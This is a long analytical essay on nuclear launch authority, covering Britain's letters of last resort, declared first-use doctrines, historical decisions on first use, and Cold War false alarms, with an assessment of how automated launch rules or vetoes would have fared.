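Britain allows for a decision not to retaliate even after an attack has killed its government. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines. According to Forces News, each "letter of last resort" sits in a safe inside another safe. Wikipedia's *Letters of last resort* reports that before writing the letters, the prime minister hears from the head of the armed forces exactly what damage a Trident missile could do, and that a commander must complete a series of checks before opening the letter.

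The reported options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to let the commander decide, or to put the submarine under American or Australian command. UK Defence Journal traces this list to a 2008 BBC radio documentary. The list is hard to confirm. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence, when asked in July 2026 for documents about the options, replied that it had none. Officials destroy the old letters unopened, so the public cannot tell whether any prime minister ruled out retaliation. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) suggests that the letters matter far less than people assume.

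A British prime minister's letter of last resort resembles an automated launch system in that somebody decides before knowing the facts. But the prime minister can decide against retaliation, and an order to retaliate takes effect only if a crew obeys it. Deciding against retaliation need not weaken deterrence, because an enemy who cannot read the letter still has to fear retaliation. Finnis and his co-authors doubted that a large organisation could bluff, but a prime minister can bluff alone. The crews must still be ready to retaliate if ordered.

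By the time a commander opens the letter of last resort, deterrence has failed, and refusing to launch could save millions of people. Lewis, writing about the Soviet bloc, noted that most of those people would be powerless subjects of the government that had attacked.

Commitment theorists want to remove this freedom because an enemy who expects a refusal has less to fear. But keeping it may weaken deterrence only slightly. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a risk of just over 5% was enough to make the target give way, so even a leader who would refuse nine times out of ten could deter an attacker with similar stakes. Kavka agrees that the mere possibility of retaliation is probably enough to deter present governments, but he worries about future leaders who are readier to gamble, and he wants deterrence to work every time.

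For that reason he is wary of a policy of keeping the weapons without deciding whether to use them. A letter that leaves the choice to the commander comes close to such a policy. He also doubts that the policy is morally better, because leaders who would retaliate in the end are no better for having put off the decision.

The chance that a person will refuse to launch is the best of the four reasons for keeping the decision human, because an automated system built to make a threat credible has to remove that chance. The freedom to refuse weakens deterrence more when the threat is of first use than when it is of retaliation, since the target has good reason to expect a refusal. That freedom is also more valuable in the case of first use, because no nuclear war has started yet.

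### Time to deliberate

Deliberation is useful because people may notice a mistake, think of an alternative or hear from the enemy. Its value apart from such results is harder to show. An hour of discussion beforehand hardly makes a massacre better, which counts against a possible argument that people who are about to kill owe their victims serious thought, much as Sparrow thinks they owe them someone who will answer for the killing.

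Delay can help even if nobody uses it to think, because a false alarm becomes obvious when no missiles arrive. Sarah Mineiro, who argued against Scharre at the CSIS debate, said that AI could give leaders more time by analysing warning data faster, but she opposed automated launch without a human on the loop. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) warns that greater speed may instead endanger human oversight of decisions and of the plans behind them. Faster analysis gives the president more time to think only if nobody uses the time saved to launch sooner.

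### The case for a rule written calmly

The decision-maker in these arguments may be wiser than a real leader. Under launch on warning, a president might have seven minutes to decide, poor information and no duty to listen to anyone. He might also be ill, drunk or furious. Scharre said that a machine will never feel sick to its stomach about the consequences of a mistake, but a leader who feels that way may panic. A leader who is free to refuse a planned launch may also be free to order one that the plan does not call for.

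A government writing a launch rule in peacetime could spend months on it, consult lawyers and scientists, and test it against past false alarms. The rule could forbid attacks on cities, or any launch before a bomb has exploded. It would still reflect human judgement, and perhaps better judgement than a terrified person could manage.

Kavka grants that people often do better by following a plan than by deciding each case afresh. But he thinks a rational person will change the plan when the stakes are high and new information arrives. In his example, someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you very ill for a day. You are paid in the morning, before you have to drink, and after that you have no reason to drink the toxin.

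A human who merely approves a machine's recommendation may add little safety. Suppose a program wrongly recommends a launch in one out of every 1,000 false alarms. A person who catches nine in ten of these mistakes reduces the rate to one in 10,000, but a person who trusts the program and catches only one in 20 barely changes it. Scharre cites the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 while its crews were nominally in control.

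Sparrow expected armies to eventually stop requiring human approval, because fighting would become too fast for it and enemies could cut the communication links it needs. The speed of an attack matters less to a state that can wait to retaliate from submarines.

All this is a good reason to distrust a decision that one leader makes in seven minutes. It is a weaker reason to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, because a government could write its rule calmly and still leave people to carry it out, as Britain does. Automation would add only the assurance that the weapons will launch even if every survivor thinks they should not.

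### Automated vetoes and delays

A machine can also hold back a launch, for example by delaying every launch order by 30 minutes unless sensors detect a nuclear explosion. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

A veto is much easier to defend than automated launch. Suppose a person and a machine would each wrongly launch in one false alarm out of 100, and their mistakes are independent. If either can launch alone, the chance of a wrong launch in a false alarm is nearly 2%. If both must agree, it is 0.01%. But requiring agreement also makes an intended launch less reliable. If each would respond correctly to a real attack 95% of the time, both would do so only about 90% of the time. Requiring agreement also gives less protection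 against a wrong launch if the same bad data can mislead both.

A mistaken launch is also irreversible, whereas a leader can usually still launch after a mistaken delay, unless an attack has destroyed the weapons or the communication links in the meantime. An enemy might try to trigger the veto to stop a country from retaliating, so a veto makes it harder to guarantee that the forces can always carry out an order. This problem matters least for a deliberate first use, since the state can choose when to strike, and most for missiles in silos, for which a 30-minute hold would in effect end launch on warning.

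An automated veto limits human judgement, since a leader might have a good reason to launch that the machine cannot recognise. But the veto cannot make anyone launch, so people remain free to refuse. Someone who wants humans to decide mainly to protect that freedom can therefore accept automated vetoes while opposing automated launch.

### What a meaningful human decision would require

Kimball calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and notes that governments have not agreed on what the phrase means. At a minimum, the person deciding would need some information from outside the system that recommends a launch. They would also need to know which parts of the briefing came from a machine, and how often that machine had been wrong.

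Kimball worries that leaders under pressure may choose from an algorithm's list of options and overlook more creative ones. Leaders should therefore be able to ask for an option not on the list, or do nothing. If they do not answer, no weapon should launch. They would also need time to ask a question and hear the reply, preferably from someone free to disagree.

A president considering first use could have time to question the reasons for launching and the freedom to decide against it. Under launch on warning, the president is still free to do nothing but has little chance to question the warning in seven minutes. Keeping machines out of that decision would not give the president more time, but planning to wait until the attack has landed would.

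## What nuclear-armed states have said and done about first use

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states openly keep the option of using nuclear weapons first. China and India have pledged not to, and Israel does not admit to having any. The table draws on the American nuclear posture reviews of 2018 and 2022, a Russian presidential decree of November 2024, a Chinese white paper on arms control of November 2025, Britain's Integrated Review of 2021, a 2020 speech by President Macron of France, an Indian cabinet statement of 2003 and a North Korean law of 2022. Pakistan and Israel have published no doctrine, so their rows are based on officials' remarks.

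| State | Declared position on first use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Possible in extreme circumstances, including a non-nuclear strategic attack on itself, allies or partners | Posture reviews, 2018 and 2022 |
| Russia | Possible if a conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus | Decree, 2024 |
| China | Never, under any circumstances | White paper, 2025 |
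| Britain | Possible in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including defence of NATO allies; deliberately vague about when | Integrated Review, 2021 |
| France | Possible in defence of vital interests, which it does not define; may begin with a single warning strike | Macron's speech, 2020 |
| India | No, except perhaps in reply to a major chemical or biological attack | Cabinet statement, 2003 |
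| Pakistan | Refuses a no-first-use pledge | Officials' remarks |
| North Korea | Possible, including when it judges an attack on its leaders or nuclear command to be imminent | Law, 2022 |
| Israel | Will not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East | Officials' remarks |

India's no-first-use pledge is weaker than China's because it includes an exception, while China's has no stated exceptions. In 2019 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that future policy would depend on circumstances. Outsiders have long asked whether China would keep its pledge if conventional missiles were destroying its nuclear forces.

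A government can also make a pledge it does not mean to keep. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, a pledge Russia dropped in 1993. East German military records, available since reunification, describe Warsaw Pact exercises in which Soviet-led forces used nuclear weapons early. The exercises do not prove what Soviet leaders would have ordered in a war, but NATO would have been unwise to rely on their promise.

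Russia's 2024 decree lowered its declared threshold for using nuclear weapons. Under the 2020 version, a conventional attack had to threaten the existence of the state. The 2024 version also lists reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing the Russian border. Fakti.bg's *Medvedev threatens nuclear weapons again* also describes this change. Ukraine has since sent large numbers of drones into Russia on many nights, and Russia has not used a nuclear weapon. The decree permits the president to launch but leaves the decision to him. A machine programmed to launch whenever one of the listed conditions was met might have started a nuclear war in response to one of these drone raids.

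### The American review of limited nuclear options

In March 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said the Trump administration would not write a new nuclear posture review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* notes that the administration's policy leaves first use open, whereas the Biden administration at least had the goal of declaring that the weapons' sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack. The Pentagon is still reviewing its nuclear forces and strategy, and that review has caused most of the argument.

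Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, previewed it at a conference in Omaha on 5 August. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that Colby said it would look for "rationally employable, limited options" with some chance of keeping escalation under control. Colby had argued for such options before he took office. He objected that large strategic strikes could cause a catastrophe out of all proportion to the dispute or, more plausibly, that the president would refuse to order them. Both officials confirmed that the declared policy on first use would stay the same. They gave little indication of whether any additional tactical weapons would be for starting a nuclear exchange or for responding to one.

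Other details come only from unnamed sources. NBC News reported the same day that the review would give less weight to "damage limitation", the requirement that American forces be able to prevent an enemy from retaliating effectively after a US first strike. The Arms Control Association's headline, *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), presents the outcome as more or less settled. Colby then told reporters that he was not trying to increase the emphasis on regional nuclear weapons and expected no radical changes, according to Calea Europeană's *Pentagon*, a Romanian report based on South Korea's Yonhap news agency. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans* reports that on 24 November two Democratic senators were still asking for a classified briefing and wanted answers by 15 December. The law requires the government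 to send Congress a summary of any change to the president's nuclear guidance 60 days before the change takes effect.

The public record contains a few speeches and an unchanged policy on first use. The reasoning behind the review is easier to find. *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, published by the National Defense University's press, describes the main military problem as defending important but "not existential" interests against major powers with nuclear weapons. Nuclear threats over such interests have the same credibility problem that NATO faced in the Cold War. Liang notes that Colby and a co-author recommended in 2022 that the United States plan limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and on China's defence industry. Some other American analysts want to use tactical nuclear weapons to stop an invasion of Taiwan. Either would be first use unless China had already used nuclear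 weapons.

If NBC's report is right, the review could lead the United States to give up trying to destroy Russian and Chinese missiles before launch, which would give both countries less reason to strike pre-emptively. It could also lead the United States to expand its set of small nuclear weapons, which would make it easier to use one in a losing regional war. Correll argues instead that more such weapons would make adversaries less willing to use their own. Some in Congress think a state's limited threats are believable only if it would also win at higher levels of escalation. One congressional staffer told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study more at odds with the president's stated position.

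### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, on the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. In the last point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

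They did not mention first use or set a date for the dialogue. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Korea Times, adds that they announced no arms-control talks and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. A government can sign it and still plan to use nuclear weapons first, because it can say that it expects one small strike to prevent a nuclear war.

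### Korea, the Taiwan Strait and Vietnam

American archives contain the fullest record of leaders discussing first use. In November 1950, as Chinese troops drove back American-led forces in Korea, President Truman told reporters that use of the atomic bomb had always been under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to object. In April 1951 Truman sent nine atomic bombs to the western Pacific, but he never ordered their use. His officials saw few good targets in Korea. They also wanted to save their small stockpile for a possible war in Europe, and worried about Soviet intervention and about opinion among allies and in Asia.

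President Eisenhower was more willing to consider first use. In February 1953 he suggested to his National Security Council that the area around Kaesong, in Korea, might be a good target for tactical atomic weapons. According to the minutes of a March meeting, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. In May the council approved a contingency plan that included nuclear strikes on China. The two sides signed an armistice in July, and Dulles later claimed that American nuclear threats had brought it about. The evidence for this is weak. Stalin died in March, and the Communist side began making concessions on prisoners of war that month, before the council approved the plan.

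Eisenhower faced the question again over small islands that Taiwan's government held off the Chinese coast. In March 1955 he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use tactical nuclear weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet. During a second crisis in 1958, according to a classified history that Morton Halperin later wrote for RAND, General Nathan Twining told colleagues that the United States would have to bomb Chinese airfields with small nuclear weapons and, if that failed, strike as far north as Shanghai. Twining accepted that this would almost certainly lead to nuclear retaliation against Taiwan. Eisenhower told his commanders to plan on using conventional weapons first, and the crisis eased after American warships began escorting supplies to the islands.

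American advisers made their most detailed military case against first use during the Vietnam War. In 1966, four scientists, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, studied the question for JASON, a group that advises the Pentagon. They estimated that cutting North Vietnam's supply routes with tactical nuclear weapons alone would take about 3,000 of them a year, because the targets were small and scattered. American bases were large and crowded, so the United States had much more to lose if the Soviet Union gave similar weapons to the other side.

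In early 1968, with a Marine base at Khe Sanh under siege, General William Westmoreland began planning to move nuclear weapons into South Vietnam in case he needed them. When President Johnson's staff learned of the plan, codenamed Fracture Jaw, Johnson stopped it. In April 1972, President Nixon's recording system taped him telling Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb than attack North Vietnam's dikes. Kissinger answered that this would be too much.

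In each case someone with authority refused or held back, even after a general had drawn up plans. But these cases all come from one country's files. Historians know far less about what Soviet leaders discussed during their 1969 border conflict with China, or what India and Pakistan have considered in their crises. Note-takers also choose what to write down, and a president's remark to an aide may be a bluff, a complaint or a serious proposal.

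### The submarine B-59

A nuclear war could also have started during the Cuban missile crisis without any leader choosing first use. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The Soviet crew had lost contact with Moscow and was suffering from extreme heat and bad air.

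The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, a radio-intelligence officer on board. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Two other officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, calmed him down, and the submarine surfaced. Orlov described an argument and a change of mind, but no vote. Popular versions add that all three officers had to agree and that Arkhipov alone voted no.

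In 1997, Arkhipov placed the danger slightly later, after the submarine had surfaced. He said that American aircraft flew low over it and fired close by, and that the captain, Savitsky, might have taken this for an attack, dived and fired back. Some veterans of the same flotilla have doubted that Savitsky came close to firing. The accounts date from decades afterwards, and no known log or recording settles the matter.

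Even the mildest version is worrying, because officers who could not contact Moscow had a nuclear weapon and reason to think they were under attack. In Orlov's version, human judgement both produced the order and reversed it. A technical lock that required a code from Moscow would have removed the danger without relying on Arkhipov's character.

### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

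Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation, and it fits the United States and the Soviet Union best. It works less well for wars against states without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan and the United States lost in Vietnam without using any, although American leaders in Korea and Vietnam had to consider how Moscow would respond.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald offers a different explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). The taboo is a proposed norm that using nuclear weapons first is unthinkable, whatever its advantages. Tannenwald argues that it grew after 1945 through public protest, diplomacy and leaders' own moral beliefs, and that it was much stronger by the Gulf War of 1991 than during the Korean War. The 1953 minutes are good evidence that some restraint existed, because Eisenhower and Dulles disliked it and had no reason to invent it. But they treated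 it as a political problem they hoped to get rid of, and they discussed targets in Kaesong, so they did not find nuclear use unthinkable.

T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), describes a weaker restraint that fits this better. He argues that leaders avoid first use largely because they expect it to damage their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. Each year without nuclear use makes ending the tradition more damaging for the country that does it. Unlike a true taboo, the tradition might still give way if the stakes were high enough for a government.

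A fourth explanation is that nuclear weapons were seldom useful in the wars that states fought. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. He wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging a single armoured division spread across the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, and that the study removed any doubt he had that they were impractical. The United States could also win the war without nuclear weapons, so its decision not to use them is weak evidence for a taboo.

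These explanations are hard to separate because one restraint can produce another. A government that finds first use abhorrent may not buy weapons suited to small battlefield targets, and its generals will then report, correctly, that nuclear weapons are of little use against such targets. To tell a taboo from a tradition, researchers would need cases in which first use offered a large advantage at little risk of retaliation and leaders still refused. There may be no such case since 1945. The difference matters for the current American review because if states have held back mainly because nuclear weapons had little military use, smaller and more accurate weapons would weaken the restraint.

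### Ukraine and Russia's threats

In autumn 2022 Ukrainian troops were advancing, and Russian forces near Kherson had a wide river behind them. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50%. But David Sanger of The New York Times reported that the CIA's figure of 50% or more applied to one scenario, in which Ukraine broke through the Russian lines and seemed about to retake Crimea. If that scenario had, say, a 20% chance of happening, a 50% risk within it would add only 10 percentage points to the overall risk. William Burns, then CIA director, later said there had been a "genuine risk".

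American officials warned Moscow privately, and Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use of nuclear weapons. Putin said in late October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. In November Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson across the river, so they were never trapped. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether Putin had seriously considered a strike or whether the warnings affected him. All four explanations of non-use fit what happened.

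Russian officials and commentators discussed tactical nuclear strikes more openly in 2026, as Ukrainian attacks deep inside Russia worsened its fuel shortage. In July the Ukrainian news site LB.ua summarised a Bloomberg report that China had repeatedly told Russia not even to think about nuclear use, and that Chinese officials had described these warnings to their European counterparts. Western intelligence agencies saw no preparations for a strike. China has leverage because it supplies more than 90% of the sanctioned technology that Russia imports for missiles and drones. Losing that supplier is the kind of consequence Paul has in mind, and Russia would face that threat even if it expected no nuclear reply.

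Dmitry Medvedev, a former president of Russia and now deputy chairman of its Security Council, published an article on the subject in a Moscow law journal on 23 November, four days after the Shenzhen summit. Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, quotes his claim that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike possible. Yeni Şafak's fuller account, *Medvedev says Russia has right, in some cases ‘obligation,’ to use nuclear*, is less alarming because it reports that Medvedev also wrote that events had so far created no "direct necessity" for nuclear use, and that Putin always weighs all the factors before deciding.

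Medvedev claimed that Russia's president is both entitled and obliged to use nuclear weapons if the conditions in the country's doctrine are met. The 2024 decree only reserves the right to use them. An obligation would make the threat more believable, as an automated launch system would, but Medvedev undermined it by saying that the conditions had already been met and Russia had not used nuclear weapons. He also cited the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion as permission for a state to use nuclear weapons to save itself, although the judges had said they could not decide that question.

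Sanders notes that Medvedev has little direct power. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that Fakti.bg cites, thinks the Kremlin regularly uses him to frighten Western governments into giving Ukraine less help. The institute does not think that Ukraine's years of strikes on Russian territory have made Russian nuclear use more likely.

### Do nuclear threats work?

Political scientists have counted cases to test whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others, and the two best-known studies reach opposite conclusions. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and a later book, used a list of 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons got their way about 20% of the time and other states about 32%. After allowing for other differences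 between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons make such threats more successful. They think that the weapons deter attacks well but that few targets believe a state would use them to win a disputed province.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig identified 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and divided them into 26 pairs of opponents. The side with more warheads achieved its basic goals in 14 pairs (54%), and the side with fewer did so in 4 (15%). He argues that a state with a larger arsenal can accept more risk because it would suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war. In the earlier brinkmanship example, cutting the threatener's loss in a disaster from 1,000 to 800 would raise the risk it could accept from 8% to 10%.

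The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having nuclear weapons helps a state get what it demands, mostly from states without them. Kroenig asks whether having more warheads than a nuclear-armed opponent helps, and he also counts a state as successful if it only wanted to keep what it had and did so. Both findings could therefore be true. Kroenig objects that many of the threats Sechser and Fuhrmann list concerned minor disputes in which nobody was thinking about nuclear weapons. They object that he counts some crises several times, once for each pair of opponents.

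Kroenig's result also depends heavily on a few judgements about who won. Counting three of the stronger side's 14 successes as failures would lower its success rate from 54% to 42%. Crediting those three to the weaker side as well would raise that side's rate to 27%. The United States often had more warheads than its opponent, and it had many other advantages, including a larger economy and navy. Sechser and Fuhrmann have more cases, but their raw percentages could mislead too, because states with nuclear weapons may make more ambitious demands.

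Both sets of cases end in 2001, so neither includes the war in Ukraine. Russia's nuclear threats did not make Ukraine surrender territory or stop attacking targets inside Russia. But Western governments were slow to supply tanks and longer-range missiles, and some officials cited fear of escalation as a reason. These governments also kept their own troops out of the war, though they might have done so without the threats.

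## False alarms of nuclear attack and what the people on duty did

Researchers use the term "inadvertent nuclear war" for a war that starts when a government mistakes a false alarm for a real attack and fires back. This has never happened, but warning systems frequently produce misleading signals. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* describes a 1958 test of the American radar line across the Arctic. One type of radar set off about 9,750 alarms, only 14% of them genuine. Another type gave up to four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it.

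By the late 1970s, American officers evaluated doubtful warnings in three kinds of telephone conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the main command posts compared their data. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and started measures to help the forces survive an attack. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), records 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four warnings led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

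### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland sent NORAD signals of a massive Soviet attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9%. The radar had picked up its own waves reflected from the rising moon (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). The designers had not thought of this, and scientists fixed the problem within weeks.

Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, had several reasons to doubt the warning. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, the computer could not predict where the missiles would land, and there were far more of them than the four intercontinental missiles American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also in New York. This popular account adds that two other radar stations could not confirm the attack, but neither was in service yet.

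Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that NORAD was at its maximum alert level. A retelling quoted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* describes crews fuelling missiles and fingers "definitely placed on buttons", but it mistakenly calls the radar White Alice, the name of a communications network in Alaska. A calmer account has better support. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a declassified official history, reports that staff quickly understood the warning to be false.

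### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the display had every sign of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation, which was written to look real, got into the live warning display.

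After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. He therefore did not confirm the usual story that a technician loaded the wrong tape.

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but working radars had detected none and the satellites had detected no launches. In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a threat assessment conference resolved the alarm in under six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack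 was under way.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown was defending his own department, but he was writing secretly to a president who could check his account.

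In a famous account, former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken by a call at three in the morning, was told that 2,200 missiles were coming, and was a minute from calling the president when he learned the alarm was false. Notes made at the time by Brzezinski's military assistant raise doubts about whether the call to Brzezinski happened, and Brzezinski may have combined two alarms. The June 1980 alarm fits his story better because it began at 2:26 a.m. and filled screens with the digit 2.

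Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had ruled out a repeat. But test data entered the system as real again on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the first day, a radar computer treated a simulated target as real. On the second, an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position. Staff spotted both errors immediately, and everyone involved in the second had known about the test in advance. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors refused because they lacked the money.

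### A faulty chip, June 1980

Early on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false report, the Pentagon's display also began to show an attack.

A 46-cent chip had failed in a device that prepared NORAD's messages. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD could not see what it was sending, so its own screens stayed clear.

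According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers disbelieved the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. But within two minutes of the first report, SAC had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the standing procedures, the conference led the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, which took off even though NORAD had by then confirmed that there was no attack.

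Technicians installed software to catch the error, but the error recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious", though he remained confident that the United States would not attack on false information. He also worried that crews accustomed to false alarms might ignore a real warning.

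### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the warning system at a centre outside Moscow indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. According to *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026), the system gave the alert its highest confidence level. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused a false detection by the system's satellites. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported a malfunction to headquarters. He later admitted that he had never been sure the alert was false, but said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, that he did not trust the new system and that ground radars had detected nothing.

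As far as outsiders know, the alarm went no further. Nazir and Imtiaz write that retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had reported an attack, but they offer no evidence for this. His superiors would still have had the radar data, and the decision to launch was not theirs. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither superpower would have considered a launch based on a single system's evidence, though Russia had an obvious interest in making that claim.

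Soviet leaders, however, were unusually afraid of an attack. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB and later the Soviet Union, said the KGB's main objective from 1981 was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles was also less safe than it now seems. Soviet leaders particularly feared a strike on their command centres, which might well have begun with only a few missiles.

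### A research rocket in 1995 and a stray missile in 2022

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators reported a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It resembled a missile fired from an American submarine, but Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. After several minutes, officers could see that the rocket would land well outside Russia.

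This alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *New Paper* cites the incident as a time when inadvertent war came close. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin was near a decision, since there was only one rocket and relations with the United States were fairly good.

In the Indian case, the missile was real. On 9 March 2022, a cruise missile launched from India crossed the border at supersonic speed and crashed about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. Pakistani officers tracked it correctly on radar. Two days later, India said it had launched the missile accidentally during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry but took no military action.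 The missile was over Pakistan for less than four minutes, so it had probably crashed before anyone could have decided on a reply.

### What an automated launch rule would have done

Suppose a machine had launched in each case after a single strong warning, or only when two different kinds of sensor agreed.

| Incident | One strong warning is enough | Two kinds of sensor must agree | Safeguards besides the officers on duty |
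|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Launch | No launch, because no second kind of sensor was in service | NORAD did not control the bombers or missiles; the president |
| Test data, 1979 | Launch, if the machine read NORAD's display | No launch, if it read the sensors directly | Direct lines from the sensors; the president |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Launch, if the machine read NORAD's messages | No launch, if it read the sensors directly | Direct lines from the sensors; NORAD's own clear screens; the president |
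| Petrov, 1983 | Launch, if five missiles were enough | No launch, because the radars saw nothing | Ground radars; the general staff; the political leaders |
| Research rocket, 1995 | Launch, if one missile was enough | Unclear, because the rocket was real | The rocket's path; calm relations; Yeltsin |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Launch, if one missile was enough | Launch, because the missile was real | The missile's harmless landing; Pakistan's leaders; no crisis at the time |

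A machine programmed to launch only after nuclear explosions would not have launched in any of these cases, provided that it measured the explosions itself. On 3 June 1980, a Pentagon display falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed. A machine that relied on that display could have registered the country as destroyed.

In 1979 and 1980 the officers mostly compared the displays with the sensor data, which software can also do. NORAD later added an alarm that sounds when it sends out a message reporting missiles, and SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes newer possibilities, including machine learning that picks out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude, and programs that recognise a faulty sensor. Such a program might have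 caught the 1980 error quickly.

A program would probably have had more trouble interpreting the significance of Khrushchev's trip to New York. Agahi also expects that machines may lack such political context.

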